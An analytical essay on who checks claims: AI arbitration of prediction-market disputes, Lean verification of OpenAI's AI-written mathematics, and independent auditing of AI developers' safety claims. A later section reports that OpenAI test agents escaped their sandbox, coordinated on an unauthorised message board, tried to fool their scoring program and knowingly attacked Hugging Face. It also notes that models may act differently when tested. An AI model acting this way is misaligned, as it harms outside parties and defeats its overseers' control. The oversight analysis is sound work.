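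Clearer contracts would help, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones need rewriting. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave language models the wording of 1,098 contracts, half of which had led to disputes. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from poor wording. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because an event can reveal ambiguity in a word that seemed clear, such as "suit" when a president wears something that is almost a suit.

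### When the company decides

Kalshi has a much simpler procedure. Its staff check each outcome against a source that the contract names in advance, such as official statistics or a league's results (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. For a contract like the one on Strategy, Kalshi would still have to choose between the sale date and the announcement date, but its customers would know who made the choice.

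Hamilton's argument about responsibility applies here. Polymarket's terms of use say that it isn't responsible for disputes over outcomes, and UMA's voters are mostly anonymous. The investor Nic Carter told The Wall Street Journal that Polymarket was passing the buck. Polymarket's own staff decided disputes until early 2022, when the company reached a settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of such markets. Handing disputes to token holders strengthened its argument that it was an offshore platform outside American rules, so it had a reason to prefer a vote besides finding the truth more reliably.

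A regulator can hold Kalshi to account more easily than it can a crowd of anonymous voters. IBTimes UK's *Trump's CFTC Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets* reported in November 2026 that the CFTC was investigating whether Kalshi had properly notified it of new contracts. The inquiry wasn't about how Kalshi had settled any bet, and the company called the problem a procedural error that affected only a handful of contracts. Polymarket leaves the decision to voters, but it has still faced legal trouble. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

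Customers have to trust Kalshi not to favour its own interests, for example by ruling for the traders who bring it the most business. They can't check this the way journalists checked UMA's voters, because Kalshi is a centralised exchange that keeps its own accounts. UMA may have more documented conflicts partly because outsiders can see more of what happens there, and the difference doesn't show that Kalshi's rulings are more accurate.

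Polymarket's system has also become somewhat more centralized. The company has occasionally overruled UMA's voters. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a plan to let only approved accounts propose outcomes, though anyone could still dispute them. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* examined software that links a new version of Polymarket to a "managed" form of UMA, which has an added administrative layer. The audit also covered a feature that can pause a request before anyone proposes an outcome.

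These changes haven't removed the conflict of interest. Under Polymarket's published rules in late November 2026, anyone could still propose an outcome, and a second dispute still went to a token vote. UMA's *FAQs* still listed the penalty as 0.1%, with no extra penalty for voting on one's own bet.

### AI models as arbitrators

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models, which have no bets of their own and can read a contract in seconds, could replace UMA's voters. They chose 259 Polymarket markets in which someone had disputed the outcome before final settlement. Five models searched the web and ruled on each market three times, and their most common answer counted as their verdict.

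| Model | Agreement with the final outcome | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Wen and colleagues treat UMA's outcome as the truth, so a model would score higher by repeating UMA's mistakes than by correcting them. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 markets, and the agreement rate doesn't show which side was right.

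Many of the 259 markets may also have been easy. A market needed a dispute to be included, but not a vote, so the set could include markets where somebody proposed an outcome too early and nobody challenged the second proposal. By then the answer was often obvious. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model searching the web might still have found a later report of the result.

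Kota tested three cheaper models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi and gave them all the same search results. The best model answered 82.4% correctly, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence got 83.4%, or about 12 more questions. The gain was small partly because the models made many of the same mistakes. When the models debated their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confidently wrong models persuading the others. Choi and colleagues had also found that discussion can make models abandon right answers.

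Kota suggests letting models settle only the questions on which all three agree with high confidence. They did so on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. People would decide the rest, where the weighted vote was right only about 71% of the time. For a company whose staff check every outcome, this would roughly halve the number of questions they have to settle, but about 12 of some 560 automatic payouts would be wrong. Staff could catch some of these errors if customers could appeal.

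The models were least accurate where contracts were hard to interpret. Their accuracy was above 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on cryptocurrencies and on companies. Kota also cites a test by Chainlink Labs, which supplies data to blockchains, where a single model answered 99.7% of sports questions correctly and 84–85% of those on politics and cryptocurrencies. Kota's experiment treats Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers, so it too measures agreement with an existing authority. To find out whether a model's rulings are better than UMA's or Kalshi's, researchers would need people with no money at stake to read the contracts and decide the disputed cases independently.

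Traders would also have a strong reason to deceive an AI arbitrator. Rahman and colleagues describe a $44 million Polymarket contract on whom an HBO documentary would name as the inventor of bitcoin. Before the broadcast, people circulated a fake leaked email and fake closing credits. Neither moved the price much, perhaps because traders who believed a forgery would lose money. A model that searches the web for evidence loses no money when it accepts a forgery. Publishing the model and its instructions would let outsiders check a ruling by rerunning the model, but would also let cheats test their forgeries on it before betting.

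## How AI-written mathematical proofs are checked

Mathematics is probably the field where people can best check an AI system's answer without trusting the system or its owner. Publishing the whole checking procedure is also much safer for mathematical proofs than for AI rulings on bets, because resubmitting an invalid step never makes it valid.

### What the kernel checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, the proof assistant OpenAI uses, the author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks whether every step follows from earlier results and the axioms, the basic assumptions of the system.

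Suppose the statement to be proved is that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Formally, if m = 2a and n = 2b, there is a whole number c such that m + n = 2c. The proof sets c = a + b, and the kernel confirms that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). If the proof set c = a + 2b instead, the kernel would reject it.

The author can find a proof by any means, including guesswork, because the proof assistant's kernel checks only the finished proof. It checks every step, so nobody has to locate an error first, whereas in AI debate two systems narrow their disagreement to one step for a judge to check. Anyone can rerun the kernel on their own computer, and a proof it rejects fails regardless of the author's reputation.

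Lean's kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and programmers have written independent kernels to recheck the same proof. An author could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom, or by using Lean's "sorry" keyword, which marks a gap to fill in later. These tricks are easy to spot because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual standard, which is that Lean accepts the proof and the proof contains no "sorry" and no extra axioms. It is harder to check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means.

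### Proving the wrong statement

In ordinary mathematics, no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, because 1/0 is undefined and 1/x is nonzero for every other x. Lean's mathematical library, however, gives every division a value and sets any number divided by zero to zero. In Lean, x = 0 therefore satisfies the equation, and the kernel accepts a very short proof that a solution exists. To ask the intended question, whoever writes the statement has to add the condition that x isn't zero, which leaves the equation with no solution.

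The convention doesn't make Lean inconsistent, because the rule that x times 1/x equals 1 applies only when x isn't zero. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the formal statement didn't express the original question. The mismatch is obvious in a one-line equation, but a research problem can depend on hundreds of lines of definitions. An AI system searching for any proof that the kernel accepts might find such a loophole before it finds a real solution. People therefore need to read the statement and its definitions, even if they never read the proof.

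A question can also fail to capture what mathematicians want to know, even before anyone translates it into Lean. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time, and OpenAI's proof concludes that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

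Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof relies on a precisely contrived external force acting on the fluid. The official Clay problem statement, written in 2000, allows such a force, but most experts wanted to know whether the flow can break down without one. Three mathematicians soon posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the most important problem was not.

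### When the paper and the formal proof differ

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. Checking the code may not verify the argument in the paper, as an example from Bastounis and colleagues shows. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The check showed that the theorem was true, even though the original proof was wrong.

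Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper needs bounds on four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean version needs bounds on five, so the Lean result is weaker. At another point, the Lean code uses a different argument and reaches a different bound. They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the paper may be relying on something the kernel never checked.

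Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than problems that no computer program can solve, because the prose can be ambiguous. This is a worst-case result, so people can still compare a particular paper with its formal version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

Mathematicians have also had to work out what the proof means. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans". Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote the first half of the argument more readably in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and finished the rewrite in November with *Part II* (2026). They claim no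 original contribution, but working through the whole argument tests it much more rigorously than reading it does.

*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) already uses OpenAI's theorem to prove a new one. This is fairly safe if the new proof needs only the statement that Lean has verified, but riskier if it also needs details from the original paper.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not yet confirmed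 these claims and that reviewing major results usually takes months or years.

Each of the ten results OpenAI published in August came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that only about 42% of the main results in the October release have one. If each family has one main result, about 156 have formal proofs and 216 don't. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that results without formal proofs might contain errors. It promised to fix problems quickly and keep earlier versions public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

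OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher, since specialists have probably not read most of the rest closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the proofs that haven't been verified in Lean.

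The way OpenAI selected the results makes formal proofs more important. The manuscripts came from a test in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Suppose a model solves 300 of these and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. If its developer publishes every convincing proof, 74 of the 374 will be wrong, or about a fifth. A formal check would remove these errors, although with more attempts a model has more chances to exploit a badly written statement. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate the risk.

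Another model's opinion is no substitute for a formal check. In an essay reprinted as Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, the mathematician Melissa Lee describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and getting the reply that at least one of the prominent results was a serious hallucination. That reply could be a useful warning or a mistake, and somebody has to examine the proof to find out.

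A formal proof also can't show that a result is new or that its author gave proper credit. After the August release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on a related problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas for its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI denied this, and checking the proof with the kernel can't settle the dispute.

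### Who reads the proofs, and who pays

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes proof, and another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean. Lei and Ren finished their readable account about two months after the announcement. The average result in the October manuscripts took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A specialist who needed two weeks to check each manuscript would take about 28 years to check all 722.

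Formal proofs save reviewers from checking every step, but people still have to check that the statement is right, understand the argument and judge whether it matters. Some of the October manuscripts are so badly written that even specialists struggle with them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some if a stranger had emailed them. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained at a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

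OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences on major AI-produced results. But journals rarely pay reviewers, and most mathematicians who check proofs are on university salaries, so universities and research funders probably pay for much of the checking. The Association for Human Mathematics called the mass release a show of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

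OpenAI changed its approach when it announced three more results on 26 October. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI's models wrote the disproof on 16 October and formalised it the next day, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom had helped develop the hypothesis, agreed to coordinate the review and asked OpenAI to publish the proof and the Lean code immediately. They also asked the research community to discuss how to credit people who check and explain AI results.

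OpenAI withheld another of the three results, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. This spares other researchers from spending months on a proof that may be wrong. But until the committee releases it, outsiders have to trust OpenAI and the committee about a proof they could otherwise examine themselves.

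### Claims about the world

A kernel can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't check premises about the world, which require measurement. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a set of equations can break down, not that real water can flow infinitely fast. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* notes that the equations treat a fluid as continuous instead of tracking its molecules.

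Most questions people ask chatbots depend on facts that a formal proof cannot check. Lean could check every calculation that leads from a hospital's records to the conclusion that a medicine works, but not whether the hospital recorded its patients' symptoms honestly. A formal proof also could not have shown whether the photograph from the White House dinner was real.

Many everyday claims also lack an agreed meaning. Someone would have to define "suit" before Lean could settle whether Zelensky wore one, and the traders would probably have argued over the definition instead.

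Software falls in between, because a programmer can state formally what a program should do and prove that it does it, but the statement can leave something out. If the statement only requires a sorting program to produce a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Nobody knows how to write a complete formal statement of a goal such as "give safe medical advice".

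Even if Lean accepted all the proofs, it couldn't verify OpenAI's account of how the company produced them, including how much help the model had. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company said that nearly every manuscript in the October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians set up by OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts and computing costs. OpenAI published no prompts and only general estimates of the computing power. Sutherland said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

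## Who checks AI developers' claims about safety

Anyone can rerun a proof check, but outsiders usually can't rerun the tests that persuade a developer its new model is safe, because the model is still private. Many of the results are private too. The developer therefore largely decides for itself whether to train the model further and whether to release it.

### Developers' own thresholds

OpenAI assesses its models under its Preparedness Framework, which it wrote itself. The April 2025 version defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff test the model, an internal group advises, and the company's leaders decide. That version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

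Developers publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. According to its *Scheming research*, the evaluation company Apollo Research tested the model for deception, sabotage and scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share. Apollo also compared it with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such outside tests as a supplement to the company's own. After the testers report their findings, OpenAI decides what to do about them.

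Two days after the system card appeared, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack doesn't show that Apollo's tests were wrong, because another model, which OpenAI used only internally, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's cyber safeguards for an experiment.

The incident does show why testing a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught it, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and they depend on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument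 because it wants to do the earlier testing, but OpenAI's own account of the attack supports the claim about timing.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist published their findings on 26 August.

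*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and that they knew the attack was out of bounds.

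OpenAI invited the investigators for two days and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis, which they valued at about $400,000. They spoke to nine researchers and could request data. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

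Both return visits led the investigators to revise the report substantially. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 records of agents that had used the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. However, because many of the records were incomplete, the records captured only a little over 90% of that activity. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, the public would have received a less reliable report under the same names.

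OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover. The seven agreed questions included one that OpenAI added, about whether the test itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. METR considers the causes in training and the planned repairs part of a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

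OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covered some of the same material. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour back to May and called the incident a failure of alignment (making a model pursue its developer's aims) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. These admissions are fairly credible because they make the company look bad. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. That claim is more self-serving and needs an outside test. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen the report before publication, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but depends mainly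 on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped them sooner.

The outside account also has a weakness, because it relied on one of the models that had joined the attack. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had copies of this model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse most of it. It produced more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They found no case of it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed one. Models also sometimes favour the company that owns them, so a second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check.

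### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. Anthropic chose METR itself. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

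Six METR staff have offices, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined information, but METR can publicly object. Evaluators with the lowest tier of access need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

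METR's standard policy is to refuse payment for such assessments, so Anthropic can't threaten to stop paying it. But Anthropic grants access voluntarily, so an evaluator that wants to keep that access has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

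Anthropic's reason may be sound, but readers still can't check how METR reached its conclusions and must rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their jobs differ:

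- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them.
- METR is examining alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

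Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can interview. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the assessors credible and welcomes their work, but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge.

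Under the terms described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That would let readers tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look. The four-month pilot runs until about March 2027, so as of December 2026 it is too early to judge how well the arrangement works.

### Auditors under the White House accord

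On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord created no new legal requirements. Each company promised to set up internal controls and a team to check them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

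Under the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor checks whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

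Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. None of the accord's four provisions prevents a company from replacing an auditor who finds too many problems. Reporting to a board committee gives the auditor some protection from managers, but the board is also part of the company.

On 3 December, the White House set dates for the companies' commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then. Some auditors may therefore start work before the minimum standards exist.

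Illinois's SB 315 legally requires AI developers to undergo audits, but this doesn't make the auditor independent if the developer can still choose, pay and replace them. Mandatory audits of polluting factories in India show how badly this arrangement can fail.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment with the state regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned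 more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors had wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 factories. Many of their reported readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Auditing firms that worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the false reports came from the incentives at least as much as from a few dishonest firms.

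The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. With random assignment but no repeat checks, for instance, auditors might have invented readings to save effort.

### From factories to AI companies

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Can the company replace the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Yes |
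| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central fund | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not Anthropic, under METR's usual policy | Yes, because access is voluntary |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Yes |

The accord's arrangement looks most like the one that failed in Gujarat. Auditors who depend on a client for repeat business have a reason to please it, whether they measure pollution or evaluate software, just as token holders who have bet on a dispute have a reason to vote for the side they bet on. This part of the Gujarat result probably carries over to AI.

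The size of the effect may not carry over to AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, but there is no equally accepted measurement of whether a model is safe. A second team could rerun the first team's tests and catch invented results, but it would not catch a test that measured the wrong thing. It would also miss a model that, unlike a chimney, recognised the test and behaved well because of it.

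Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors to match at random. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and few organisations can evaluate them. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a random draw from such a small pool would often pick the same evaluator. AI evaluators also need access to secrets worth billions of dollars, which the auditors in Gujarat did not.

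The factories' reports went to a regulator that could punish them, which is probably why more honest audits led to less pollution. Under the White House accord, the reports go to the company's own board, so even an honest audit might change nothing.

### One regulator or many evaluators

A public regulator could apply the same threshold to every developer, demand documents and stop a release. A company couldn't dismiss it, and the public would know whom to blame for a bad decision, which was Hamilton's main reason for preferring a single decision-maker. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of America's National Transportation Safety Board. Airlines don't choose which questions the board asks when it investigates a plane crash.

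Public authorities can already go further than invited evaluators in some cases, because a court can order a company to hand over evidence that it would not show an evaluator. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. OpenAI can contest these allegations.

The danger of a single public checker is that developers need to influence only one body. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a June 2026 federal order on government review of advanced models. A draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model. After objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI, the signed version gave it 30. There can be good reasons for a shorter review, so the change doesn't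 prove regulatory capture. But the order also revived a type of review that the same president had abolished 17 months earlier, which shows how much a single checker can depend on whoever holds office.

A regulator also has to know where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) describes a related experiment that more than doubled the likelihood of inspection for randomly chosen factories in Gujarat. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution didn't fall significantly. The regulator was already using its own judgment to target the worst polluters, and the extra inspections didn't uncover more of them. An AI regulator without experienced staff might likewise carry out many inspections and miss the dangerous cases.

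Competing evaluators bring different expertise, and one may notice what another misses. A developer that wins over one evaluator still faces scrutiny from the others. But this protection disappears if the developer can choose which verdicts the public sees.

Suppose five evaluators each mistakenly approve an unsafe model 20% of the time, independently of one another. A developer that consults all five in private about an unsafe model and publishes only a favourable verdict will have one to publish 67% of the time. If it has to publish every verdict and needs all five approvals, the unsafe model gets through only 0.03% of the time. As with Sah and Stiglitz's screeners, the stricter rule also rejects more good candidates. If each evaluator approves a safe model 90% of the time, requiring all five approvals blocks 41% of safe models. More unsafe models will pass under this rule if the evaluators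 share methods or rely on the same AI model for their analysis.

Evaluators who compete for a developer's business may also become more lenient without being told to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms may provide it. Such a rule could exclude incompetent auditors, but the auditors in Gujarat needed the regulator's approval and still passed most of the factories that broke the particulate limit.

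A government could combine the two approaches by applying the Gujarat design to AI. A public body would assign evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, publish every verdict and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. Developers could no longer choose a lenient evaluator, and the public body wouldn't need to do all the technical work. Developers would still have a strong reason to lobby over which evaluators qualify and how much confidential evidence those evaluators may publish.
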